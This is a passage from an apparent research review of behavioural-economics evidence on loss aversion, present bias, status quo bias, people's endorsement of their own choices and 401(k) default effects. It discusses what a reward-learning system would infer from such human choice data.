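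These results mean that adding people from more countries would not average the pattern away. But the pattern is a tendency, and many individual choices do not show it. Of the paired choices, 47% fitted only prospect theory, 44% fitted both prospect theory and the textbook account, and 9% fitted neither. Loss aversion was not among the six effects tested, so evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

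### How large loss aversion is, and in whom

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 papers. On average, a loss counted 1.955 times as much as an equal gain, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. That average is a little below the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman got from 25 students.

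Loss aversion varies widely around the average. An earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021), puts the standard deviation between papers at 0.74. With the skewed curve fitted there, this implies that 95% of papers have true averages between about 0.9 and 3.8. Individuals vary even more. In the 85 cases with both a mean and a median across a study's participants, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians averaged 1.71. A few extremely loss-averse people pull the mean up, so a prior centred on the mean would make the typical person look about twice as averse to losses as they are.

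About half of the studies in that collection drew their participants from universities, and students can differ from the general public in the errors they make. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, offered a representative sample of 1,000 US adults a coin flip that would win them $10 or lose them $12. The bet loses $1 on average, but 60% took it, compared with 28% of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists who were asked to predict the results were nearly right about the students (31%) but expected about the same rate among the general public (30%).

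If someone takes that bet and values such small sums in proportion to their size, they weigh a loss at most 10/12, or 0.83, times as heavily as a gain. Chapman and colleagues call such people loss tolerant. They also measured each person's attitude to losses with a longer series of questions, choosing each question based on the earlier answers. In three such measurements, 47% to 57% of adults were loss tolerant, compared with 16% to 32% of students. The procedure initially assumed that people are considerably loss averse, so it was not biased toward finding loss tolerance. In the representative sample, 31% of the 138 people who were under 35 and had been to college were loss tolerant, similar to the students. This suggests that the difference comes from the people rather than from how the two groups took the survey.

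A learner that pooled students' choices would therefore acquire a dislike of losses. If the choices came from a cross-section of Americans instead, much of the effect would cancel in the average, because two groups of similar size lean in opposite directions.

### Loss aversion and the format of the question

The way researchers ask also changes how loss averse people appear. In a common design, people see a list of coin flips in which the possible gain stays at $6 while the possible loss rises from $2 to $7. Someone with no clear view might accept the first half of the list, taking a possible loss of $4 but refusing one of $5. The formula in *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) averages 6/4 and 6/5, which gives this person a loss aversion of 1.35. Chapman and colleagues point out that in some lists, people can show loss tolerance only by accepting the worst bet.

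The range of amounts has a similar effect. If gains in an experiment go up to $40 but losses only to $20, a $20 loss is the largest possible loss, while a $20 gain is in the middle of the range. Chen cites a 2015 experiment by Walasek and Stewart in which changing the relative ranges of gains and losses moved the estimate of loss aversion from below 1 to well above 2.

Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed Brown and colleagues' data in 2025 with these objections in mind. For bets with equal gains and losses that were not presented in an ordered list, the average loss aversion coefficient was 1.07, not significantly different from 1. This figure comes from Yechiam and Tarabeih, and Yechiam, a long-standing critic of loss aversion, co-wrote both papers. Brown and colleagues, however, found in the same body of work that few features of a study's design were associated with substantially different estimates.

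Other estimates of loss aversion fall in between. An earlier analysis by Walasek and colleagues, described by Brown and colleagues, fitted a single model to the raw data of 17 articles and got 1.31. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports values between 1.25 and 1.45, only slightly lower for small stakes. However, FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records five studies by Zeif and Yechiam with 2,001 participants. When gains and losses were symmetrical and came in random order, participants showed no loss aversion for small amounts. Zeif and Yechiam did find loss aversion when they used the format of the study they were replicating.

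These estimates differ by a large amount in money. Someone with a loss aversion of 1.07 would accept a coin flip that might lose them $10 only if they could win at least $10.70. At 1.31 they would need $13.10, and at 1.955 they would need $19.55. Some loss aversion probably remains when the questions are balanced, at least among students, but a good part of the textbook figure seems to come from the format of the questions.

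### Present bias for money and for effort

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries about hypothetical payments. Americans, for example, chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. The survey raised or lowered the later amount depending on each person's answers, to find roughly how large it had to be for them to wait, and used that amount in further questions. People counted as present-biased if they took the smaller payment when it was available now but would have waited a year for the larger one when both were in the future.

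The survey tested four main inconsistencies of this kind. The rarest appeared in 13.8% of people and the most common in 40.1%, with present bias somewhere between. So present bias occurs all over the world, but a minority of people showed it on this test. Differences between countries explained only 8% of the variation in present bias, and less of the variation in the others.

The test can miss very impatient people. Someone who always takes the earlier payment never reverses a choice, so they count as consistent. Ruggeri and colleagues found fewer cases of present bias where inflation was high, although people there were keener on immediate gains. A learner that relied on reversals would detect little present bias in those countries, and it would still have to infer whether the impatience was a value, a mistake, or a sensible response to inflation.

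A period as long as a year is also poorly suited to studying the moment of temptation. *How Soon Is Now?* (Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela, 2017) examined much shorter delays with 494 people in Nairobi. Each participant made 48 decisions about how to divide a sum between an earlier and a later date, and each shilling they gave up at the earlier date brought them between 1.1 and 4 shillings at the later one. Participants were paid by phone. When the earlier date was the day of the experiment, one group received that payment as they left the session and another at the close of business.

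Those few hours accounted for nearly all of the present bias. In the first group, $\beta_{\text{now}}$ was between 0.90 and 0.92, meaning that people marked down everything later by 8% to 10%. In the second group, the markdown was under 1%. This may explain why Andreoni and Sprenger found no present bias in a 2012 experiment with undergraduates who received cheques in their campus mailboxes by the end of the day.

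O'Donoghue and Rabin's warning about money applies here, because people who can borrow or save have no reason to care exactly when a payment arrives. If the participants in Nairobi had reasoned this way, those with savings would have taken every offer that more than doubled their money in four weeks. Most of them turned down at least part of such an offer at some point. They seem to have treated the payments as money to spend, which makes the experiment a better test of present bias than the theory suggests.

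Experiments that use effort avoid this difficulty because people can't save effort up. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger that directly compared effort with money. Participants showed present bias when they divided up work, but only a little when they divided up money. They allocated 41% of the money to the earlier date when that date was today, and 38% when it was not.

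Across these experiments, people are consistently biased towards whatever is immediate, and the bias largely disappears when nothing is immediate.

### Status quo bias and its rivals

Samuelson and Zeckhauser's inheritance question provides weaker evidence than the size of the effect suggests. The 50% who kept the high-risk shares were nine of 18 students, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 74%. The size of the effect also depended heavily on the option, since making the moderate-risk company the status quo increased its popularity much less.

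Researchers also disagree about what causes status quo bias. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, notes that it has several possible explanations, including inertia. If people keep what they have because giving it up feels like a loss, a learned reward function would wrongly penalize giving things up, which could also distort advice about selling a house or leaving a job. If they keep it out of inertia, because they never get round to choosing, the function would wrongly reward doing nothing, even where nothing would be lost by acting.

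Experiments do not cleanly separate loss aversion from a preference for staying put. Refusing a bet usually leaves people where they were, so someone who just prefers to stay put can look loss averse. Chapman and colleagues give this as one reason earlier estimates of loss aversion may be too high. Collins, however, concludes that loss aversion typically appears even when refusing the bet is not the status quo. If both are right, the preference for staying put inflates some estimates of loss aversion but does not fully explain it.

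### The same person in different tasks

The comparisons so far have been between groups of people. Individuals often do not carry errors involving risk from one task to another.

Besides the coin flip that loses a dollar on average, Chapman and colleagues offered their representative sample a choice between $5.90 for certain and an even chance of $15, which is worth $7.50 on average. 60% accepted the losing bet and 61% turned down the favourable one, so at least 21% did both. A learner would conclude from the first choice that these people like risk, and from the second that they avoid it. The students took the losing bet less often and the favourable one more often.

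More generally, the errors that researchers find also depend on how they measure them. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates of prospect theory's parameters from 166 papers. The averages had the shape that the theory predicts, but the estimates varied systematically with the procedure used to elicit them. In one well-known case, which Yechiam and Tarabeih mention in passing, people give rare events too much weight when they read the probabilities and too little when they learn them by trying the options. Someone who overpays for a lottery ticket may also ignore a rare fault that they have never experienced in their car.

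Few people show every inconsistency that prospect theory describes. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* counted how many pairs of each participant's choices fitted prospect theory but not the textbook account, and the most common count was five. The paper compares this with a study by Millroth and colleagues, who tested nine such patterns on people who were mostly weak with numbers. In that study, the most common count was two, and nobody showed all nine.

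Inconsistencies about time cluster a little more within the same people. If the four main inconsistencies in Ruggeri and colleagues' survey were independent, at least 62% of people would have shown one or more. That minimum assumes that the two of middling frequency were as rare as the rarest. The actual share was 54%, and 33% showed several, so some people are more prone to these inconsistencies than others. Part of the clustering may come from the survey itself, because its questions all built on the same starting answers and someone who always prefers the earlier payment cannot show some of the inconsistencies.

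The link between cognitive ability and risk taking makes it doubtful that each person has a general level of irrationality that a learner could estimate in one task and use in the next. In Chapman and colleagues' surveys, people who scored higher on cognitive ability were less averse to risk when they could only gain, which is closer to textbook behavior. When losses were possible, both groups departed from textbook behavior, with high scorers being loss averse and low scorers loss tolerant. Other findings on ability and loss aversion are mixed. Chapman and colleagues cite Stango and Zinman, who also found more loss aversion among high scorers in a large US sample, and Andersson and colleagues, who found no relationship in Denmark.

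A person's attitude to losses is somewhat stable over time. When Chapman and colleagues measured 2,000 people twice, six months apart, the results were about as stable as those for patience and risk aversion. Loss-tolerant people also reported gambling more and holding a larger share of their assets in stocks, whereas the measures of risk aversion were only weakly related to what people did outside the survey. A pooled prior would pick up this kind of regularity if it could distinguish between individuals.

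### What a pooled prior would absorb

The Gaussian illustration with phone contracts and bank accounts assumed an error of 0.4 in every task. Suppose now that the error $b_i$ varies from task to task, with mean $\bar b$ and variance $s^2$. As tasks accumulate, the learner's prior tends to a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean} = \mu + \bar b, \qquad \text{variance} = \tau^2 + s^2$$

where $\mu$ is the true average value and $\tau$ the true spread between tasks. The constant part of the error shifts the prior, and the part that changes only widens it. With the same numbers as before ($\mu = 1.0$, $\tau = 0.5$, noise of 1.0), the learner ends up with these estimates in a new task where the true value is 1.0 and the person makes no error:

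| Error across earlier tasks | Error in the prior's mean | Weight of the prior, in demonstrations | Estimate after one error-free reading of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 in every task | 0.40 | 4.0 | 1.32 |
| +0.4 in half the tasks, none in the rest | 0.20 | 3.4 | 1.16 |
| +0.4 in 80% of tasks, −0.4 in 20% | 0.24 | 2.8 | 1.18 |
| +0.4 in half the tasks, −0.4 in half | 0 | 2.4 | 1.00 |

Status quo bias always favours whatever is already in place, so it comes closest to the first row if the reward function has a term for "currently in place". A reward function that scores only the options themselves would absorb much less of the bias if the status quo differs between tasks. For example, if each of three investments had been the status quo for a third of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students, about 31% would have chosen the high-risk company overall, fairly near the 25% who chose it when there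 was no status quo.

Present bias fits the second row. It enters the shared estimate at reduced strength, and it is weaker when fewer of the tasks involve an immediate reward or effort. A learner that pools mostly long-range decisions, such as choices between savings plans, would learn little of the bias. It would learn much more from records of what people eat or when they stop working.

Inconsistent risk attitudes belong in the lower two rows because their direction changes with the format and with the person. They are therefore the least dangerous of the three when a learner's tasks are varied. But if all the data come from one kind of question, the bias that question produces won't cancel out. From students' answers to a thousand ordered lists of coin flips, a learner would infer a strong aversion to losses, and the inference would appear well supported.

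### Stakes, tasks and unknown preferences

Laboratory stakes are mostly small, and many are hypothetical. Ruggeri and colleagues used sums of about a tenth of a month's household income, but no payment depended on the answers. They cite evidence that hypothetical choices resemble real ones. The Nairobi experiment is more convincing about real stakes, since the median participant earned over four times their usual daily spending. Still, we can't infer how people treat a mortgage from how they treat a $12 loss, and the disagreement about loss aversion at small stakes shows that the effect of scale is not settled.

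The tasks in these experiments are also unusually alike. Economists treat choosing between lotteries and choosing between dated payments as different tasks, but both are short questions about money with all the figures on the page. An assistant would apply what it learned from someone's shopping to their diary or travel plans. Agreement between two lottery questions is little evidence that errors carry over between tasks that different. If anything, the fact that people's errors differ even between these similar formats suggests that they would vary more across less similar tasks.

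The most serious gap is that the experimenters do not know what their participants really want. They count a choice as an anomaly when it departs from a formula or conflicts with another choice, but neither makes the choice a mistake. The adults who accepted a losing coin flip may have enjoyed the flip, and people who refuse good bets may be unable to afford a loss, like Chen's agent near ruin. The experimenters did not ask participants whether they would stand by their choices.

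## Laboratory experiments: whether people stand by these choices

Other experimenters have asked people whether they stand by such choices, or built tasks where the same pattern of choices can only be a mistake.

### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, call a choice a mistake if it breaks a rule the person wants to follow and the person would change the choice after understanding the conflict. This is close to asking what people endorse on reflection. They tested this definition on 110 people, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, and paid them according to their decisions.

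Participants first saw six rules of consistent choice, with coloured circles standing for lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a later choice for them or to make that choice themselves. About 85% chose the rule. Participants also saw the opposite of each rule, such as that someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick C over A. Only about 10% wanted these, so participants were not just agreeing with whatever they saw.

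Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had taken from studies where people tended to break the rules. People who had chosen a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not chosen it, a difference that could easily be chance. Finally, participants saw each conflict on one screen, with the rule next to their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

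| Rule | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If A is your pick from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | Ignore a part that both lotteries share, whatever it is | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
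| Independence | If you pick A over B, pick a chance of A over the same chance of B | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Opposites of the six | | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(The remaining participants changed something but stayed inconsistent, or changed both the rule and their choices.)

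When people resolved a conflict, they usually changed their choices to fit the rule. But the results are much less clear for independence, the rule that matters most for prospect theory. By this rule, someone who prefers $23 for certain to an 80% chance of $30 should also prefer a 20% chance of $23 to a 16% chance of $30, because the second pair offers a 20% chance of receiving the option chosen from the first. Yet more people choose the $30 gamble in the second pair than in the first, which economists call the common ratio effect. Participants changed their choices in only a third of their conflicts with independence.

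The other two-thirds were not necessarily matters of taste, because participants must sometimes stand by plain mistakes. Breaking the dominance rule means accepting a worse chance of money for nothing in return. It is hard to imagine a taste for that, yet participants left half of those conflicts alone. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that rules about mixing lotteries may be hard to follow even with an explanation. Tiredness may also have played a part, since leaving a conflict alone took no effort. In a variant that produced more conflicts per person, participants left 33% of the first conflicts unresolved but 65% of the last.

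Revisions can also exaggerate how many choices were mistakes. In a fifth of conflicts with the opposite rules, participants changed sensible choices to fit a silly rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck then ran a simpler version online with 500 people, covering only independence and its opposite. People changed their choices to fit each rule in 31% of conflicts, which gives no evidence that they saw special merit in independence.

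The online version also included a cognitive reflection test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. Low scorers changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36% against 17%). High scorers did the two about equally often (27% and 30%). If people broke independence simply because they failed to think, we would expect high scorers to be more likely than low scorers to change their choices to fit it.

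Economists have disagreed for decades about whether people stand by these choices. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the textbook theory of risky choice, wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error" by reversing one of his own preferences. But according to Nielsen and Rehbeck, few of Slovic and Tversky's participants in 1974 changed their answers to the Allais problem and a similar one after reading arguments on both sides. Nielsen and Rehbeck still conclude from the experiments as a whole that people often revise towards consistency. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 that tested whether people break the theory's rules by mistake or on purpose.

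### Taking the risk out of a lottery

Asking people to revise their choices depends on their understanding how those choices conflict. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) avoided this problem by using options with an objectively correct value. Participants saw a set of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one randomly chosen box. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the total contents of all the boxes divided by 100, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. To value a set, they went down a list of sure amounts and marked where they began to prefer the money to the boxes.

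A cautious person may reasonably value the lottery at less than $22.50, but anyone who values the mirror at less is giving up money. On average, the 184 participants in the main experiment undervalued both. They overvalued both when only 10 boxes were full. The pattern reversed for losses, as prospect theory predicts for lotteries. Overall, the pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

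Participants also showed something like loss aversion in the mirrors. Suppose half the boxes contain $15 and the other half a loss of $10. The mirror then pays a certain $2.50, but a participant who required more than $15 in the winning boxes would turn it down and get nothing. On average, participants required more than the $10 at which the mirror breaks even, and this effect was about 80% as strong as in the lotteries. People who made larger errors in the mirrors also departed further from average value in the lotteries (the correlation was 0.62). Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a preference about risk is a mistake people make because such options are hard to value.

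Critics replied that the participants had been confused. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and found that 75% of participants had answered at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises behavioural research, Simonsohn added that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

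Confusion matters here because careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. A value picked at random between $0 and $25 will be above $2.50 nine times out of ten and below $22.50 nine times out of ten. So careless participants will overvalue the set with 10 full boxes and undervalue the set with 90.

Oprea's *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025) objects to the use of medians. Participants without comprehension errors still misvalued the mirrors on average, and about 75% of their deviations were in the direction prospect theory predicts. The link between a person's errors on mirrors and on lotteries also remained. Oprea adds that the comprehension questions were meant to teach participants the task, and that participants made fewer errors as they worked through them.

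The reply shows that the errors persisted, but not what caused them. Random answers would also fall mostly on the prospect-theory side, and someone who stops paying attention will probably do so for both lotteries and mirrors, which would produce the correlation. Simple choices between two options avoid this problem, since random answers only pull the results towards an even split. But such experiments have produced conflicting results. According to Oprea, Ferdinand Vieider found almost identical choices with and without risk, while George Wu, one of the critics, found large differences.

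### Three ways of detecting a mistake

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments on this question, with more than 4,000 participants. In the risky tasks, people chose between a sure amount and a gamble, such as $25 or an 80% chance of $30. In the riskless tasks, a formula replaced the gamble, so the choice was between $25 and 0.8 × $30, which is $24. The sure amount was $1 more than the alternative's average payment in half the tasks and $1 less in the other half, so someone who cared only about average payment would take it 50% of the time.

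In one group, participants took the sure amount in 76% of the risky tasks and 64% of the riskless ones. The common ratio effect also appeared in both. By Oprea's reasoning, caution about small gambles would be largely a mistake. But Bernheim and colleagues also had participants fill in tables showing what each option paid. When they looked only at tasks that participants had understood, or made the absence of risk more obvious, the pattern mostly faded in the riskless tasks but remained in the risky ones. In a group that filled in the tables before choosing, people took the sure amount in 75% of the risky tasks they had described correctly and 67% of those they had not, so misunderstanding does not explain their caution.

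Bernheim and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each choice, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the risky tasks, people took the sure amount 43% of the time when their confidence was below 50, and 78% of the time otherwise. If low confidence is a sign of error, this suggests that the mistake was choosing the gamble.

None of these methods is reliable enough to use alone. Even in the riskless tasks, where one answer was right, the tables failed to flag about a quarter of the wrong choices. Low confidence is also ambiguous, because people who report it may just mean that a gamble could turn out badly. Enke and Graeber (2026) tested this with a follow-up question in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*. When people had attributed their doubt mainly to not knowing what they would receive, they said in 74% of their answers that this made it hard to tell which choice was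 best. Enke and Graeber suggest that such choices may result from imperfect information about what would suit the person, rather than from mistakes or unusual tastes. They also point out that nobody has established whether caution about small gambles is a mistake.

### Shrinking a payment without delaying it

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, applied the riskless idea to waiting. Instead of valuing $50 in 12 months, people valued $50 that shrinks 12 times, by 4% each time, and is paid immediately. The correct answer is

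$$50 \times 0.96^{12} \approx 30.6$$

People undervalued payments that shrank only a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. Real delays produce a similar pattern, called hyperbolic discounting: people discount steeply over short delays but only slightly more as delays get longer. When Enke and colleagues fitted the beta-delta model to the shrinking payments, they estimated a $\beta_{\text{now}}$ of 0.85. That estimate would normally count as clear present bias, but these payments involved no delay.

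Careless answers could also produce this pattern, so the other evidence matters. With real delays, people who were confident in their choices discounted at a nearly constant rate, and those who answered the same question inconsistently departed more from a constant rate. Describing the amounts or delays in a more complicated way made the pattern stronger. But for risky choices, the confident people in Bernheim and colleagues' experiments were more cautious. The evidence of a mistake is therefore stronger for hyperbolic discounting than for caution about small gambles.

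But a learner should not treat all present bias as bad arithmetic. Enke and colleagues found that the problem does not affect estimates made by delaying both payments by the same amount. The Nairobi experiment is also hard to explain this way, because a few hours' wait removed most of the present bias without changing the calculations people had to do.

### When there is no settled preference to recover

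Psychologists have long suspected that people sometimes have no settled preference until someone asks, which makes it harder to say whether a choice departs from what they really want. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research, including Paul Slovic's 1995 account of how people construct preferences from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. A classic example is the preference reversal that Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971, in which people choose option A over option B but give B the higher value when asked to put a number on each.

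Political opinions can be even less settled. In 1964, Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times and found only a weak relationship on several issues. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and gave an answer anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues call these answers non-attitudes, and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which still partly reflect what a person cares about. For example, if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, it may be reasonable to say they weakly prefer A.

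A reward function cannot represent a reversal, because it gives each option a single number. Suppose people's choices imply that A is worth one unit more than B, while the prices they give imply that B is worth one unit more than A. A learner that averages the two will put A ahead by 0.4 if 70% of its data are choices, and B ahead by 0.4 if 70% are prices. A better model of human error would not help, because neither answer is the real value plus an error.

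In Oprea's experiments, switching from price lists to another standard way of eliciting values changed people's answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. At least some of these valuations seem to depend more on the procedure than on any attitude to risk.

Ghafouri and colleagues list signs of a genuine preference: it stays stable over time and across equivalent wordings, predicts what people do, and fits with their related attitudes. If people who rate AI text didn't notice when someone swapped their choice for the other option (choice blindness), that would be a warning sign that their ratings may not reflect genuine preferences. Chapman and colleagues found attitudes to losses fairly stable and related to behaviour, but these attitudes also change with the format of the question. This pattern fits a real but loosely formed attitude better than a fixed taste or a non-attitude.

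### Which biases look like mistakes

Whether people stand by their choices about risk depends on which inconsistency the learner is trying to correct. Caution about small gambles looks most like a preference, since the people who show it understand the gamble and feel sure of their choice. The common ratio effect is not clearly a preference or a mistake. When people see that their choices conflict with the rule, some change their choices, others give up the rule, and many do neither. The tendency to overvalue long shots in price lists is probably partly a mistake and partly a product of the method.

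Loss aversion is probably part taste and part error. When Oprea repeated the experiment with students and five times the stakes, their loss aversion was 54% as strong in the riskless versions of the lotteries as in the lotteries themselves. Taken at face value, this means that about half of the students' loss aversion was a valuation error and the other half may have been a taste. The share due to error could be lower if some students mistook the riskless versions for lotteries, or higher if real risk makes valuing harder. A learner that removed all loss aversion from its reward function would therefore risk removing something people value.

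For delayed money, the evidence suggests that people make mistakes when comparing long and short waits, but it is less informative about the pull of an immediate reward. Enke and Graeber report in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Some people may therefore not stand by their impatience, although following an expert when unsure is not the same as agreeing. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest testing rules about time in the same way as rules about lotteries, but the result would probably depend on whether people revised their choices while facing the temptation or at a distance from it.

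The evidence on status quo bias is the least direct, because none of these experiments varied which option people already had. The closest parallel is Nielsen and Rehbeck's consistency rule. 85% of participants wanted to follow it, and when their choices broke it, they usually favored the rule over those choices. The rule arguably covers cases where only the wording of a question makes an option the status quo, but not cases where switching takes real effort.

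## Field data: defaults, insurance and saving

US employers have changed which option people start with, for thousands of employees and with real money, which those experiments did not do. They made this change in the 401(k), a workplace pension plan to which employees contribute a share of their pay and employers usually add a matching contribution. New employees used to have to sign up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs them up at a preset contribution rate and they can opt out.

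### Pension saving before and after a new default

In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea studied a large company that introduced automatic enrolment. Fifteen months later, participation was 48 percentage points higher among new employees and 11 points higher in the company as a whole, according to a later chapter by Choi, Laibson and colleagues. Many of the new participants also kept the company's preset contribution rate and investment fund, which few employees hired earlier had chosen.

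The effect of automatic enrolment on participation varies a lot. Laibson, Madrian and Choi reviewed earlier research and found increases of 26 to 91 points. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) describes an experiment in Afghanistan that assigned employees to savings accounts at random. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 points, as much as a 50% matching contribution would have.

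Suppose a learner receives records like these and has no concept of a default. Say that 38% of new employees joined the plan before the change and 86% after it. (These levels are invented, but they have Madrian and Shea's 48-point gap.) Under the noisy-rationality formula with $\beta = 1$, the reward for joining, relative to not joining, is

$$\ln\frac{0.38}{0.62} \approx -0.5 \ \text{ before, and } \ \ln\frac{0.86}{0.14} \approx 1.8 \ \text{ after.}$$

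The learner concludes that employees hired in one year would rather not save, and that those hired in the next are keen to.

The first conclusion looks even stronger once the learner accounts for employer contributions. In a 2019 draft of *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane examined 34 firms that added 50 cents to each dollar an employee saved, up to 6% of pay. Before the firms introduced automatic enrolment, the median new employee saved nothing in the first year. A learner would infer that this person prefers $1 of pay to $1.50 in a pension, and so values a pension dollar at less than 67 cents. Under automatic enrolment, the median new employee saved about 3% of pay, which implies that they value a pension dollar at more than 67 cents.

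Pooling the two groups does not solve the problem, because the size and even the sign of the inferred reward then depend on the share of employees from each group. With equal numbers from each, 62% of employees join and the inferred reward is 0.5. If four-fifths of the data come from before the change, 48% join and the reward is −0.1.

A learner with a term for the default does better. If the default has an equally strong effect in both directions, the two rewards average about 0.7, so 66% of employees would join if there were no default. Goldin and Reck's method instead uses only people who would ignore the default, and estimates that 38/(38 + 14), or 73%, of them want to join. Among all employees, the share who want to join could be anywhere from 38% to 86%.

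### What people do later

First-year records exaggerate how much automatic enrolment adds to people's savings. In *Smaller than We Thought*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early studies did, suggests that the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of income, but the full estimate is 0.6%.

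At the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, the estimate starts at about 2.1% of income. It drops to 1.4% when Choi and colleagues use five years of behaviour and subtract the matching contributions that employees forfeit by leaving early, and to 0.6% when they also subtract savings that people withdraw when they change jobs. Nine firms is a small sample, and the long-run figures assume people behave the same way in every later job.

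Part of the gap closes because employees who have to sign up eventually do, and then raise their contributions faster than those enrolled automatically. In Choukhmane's 34 firms, the median employee hired before the change had saved as much in total after three years as the median employee hired after it. The published version, *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025), draws on more than 100 US plans and also finds only modest average gains after three years, though savings were more equal. A learner that used three-year totals would therefore infer nearly the same wish to save for the median employee in both groups, while one that used first-year data would infer opposite wishes. Among the lowest savers the gap persisted, and the records don't show whether they didn't want to save or never got round to it.

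The withdrawals can also be explained in opposite ways. Employees who left a firm took out 42% of their balances in cash. They may have been present-biased and spent money they would later wish they had kept, or they may never have wanted to save and took their money back at the first opportunity. Employers made some of these withdrawals themselves, because they could close an account holding less than $1,000 and send the former employee a cheque without asking. Almost all the money in such accounts left the pension system, compared with about half in accounts just above the limit. A learner that treated every withdrawal as the employee's decision would attribute some employers' decisions to their employees.

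A preference for saving inferred from someone's behaviour in one job can also fail to predict what they do in the next. The UK introduced automatic enrolment in stages, starting with the largest employers, so some people moved from a firm that had it to one where they had to sign up. Choukhmane compared them with people who joined the same firm in the same year but had not been automatically enrolled before. The previously enrolled group was about 12 percentage points less likely to join the new plan (95% confidence interval from under 1 point to about 25). A learner that inferred a wish to save from their behaviour in the old job would have predicted that they were more likely to join. Choukhmane's explanation is that people who have already saved more need to save less, in which case their choice was not a mistake. They may also have expected the new employer to enrol them.

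### Is it the money or the form?

Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, modelled several explanations for why people stay with a default, including procrastination and inattention. They found that the best default and the size of the welfare effects depend on the explanation. If people stay because changing the default is a nuisance, they estimated that the nuisance would have to be equivalent to an average cost of around $2,000, which is implausibly high for filling in a form. Choukhmane estimates the cost at about $250.

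The difference comes mostly from assumptions about how much people lose by waiting. Someone who saves nothing in the first year and 6% of pay in the second gets about the same matching contributions as someone who saves 3% in both. Waiting can also be sensible because people who leave early may forfeit the employer's contributions. At four of the nine firms Choi and colleagues studied, employees kept none of these contributions unless they stayed more than three years.

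Even $250 is not a measure of trouble alone. Choukhmane notes that the figure combines paperwork, the effort of working out what to do, and present bias, which makes a small cost look large. Suppose an employee earning $36,500 could get $547.50 a year, or $1.50 a day, in matching contributions by signing up, and signing up takes effort worth $20. With a $\beta_{\text{now}}$ of 0.9, doing it tomorrow feels like a cost of

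$$0.9 \times (20 + 1.50) = 19.35,$$

which is less than 20, so the employee leaves it until tomorrow. An employee who doesn't foresee having the same thought tomorrow can put it off all year. An observer who assumes that people are consistent would conclude that signing up costs this person at least $547.50, or that they don't want a pension.

In this example, people are tempted to avoid the form rather than to spend the money. Contributions usually start with a later pay packet, so someone choosing a rate is deciding about future income. Choukhmane tested a version of the model in which present bias acted on the contributions themselves, and rejected it based on the data. That fits the Nairobi experiment, where most of the present bias disappeared when the money was a few hours away.

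Choukhmane also used pension records to test whether loss aversion explains why people stick with the default, a question that laboratory experiments had left open. The records came from 86 firms that already enrolled employees automatically and then raised the default contribution rate. If employees measure losses of take-home pay from the default, a higher default should make larger contributions feel less like losses, and fewer people should choose very low rates. Instead, when the default rose by three percentage points, participation fell by 2.5 points and the share of employees contributing something below the old default rose by 3.2 points.

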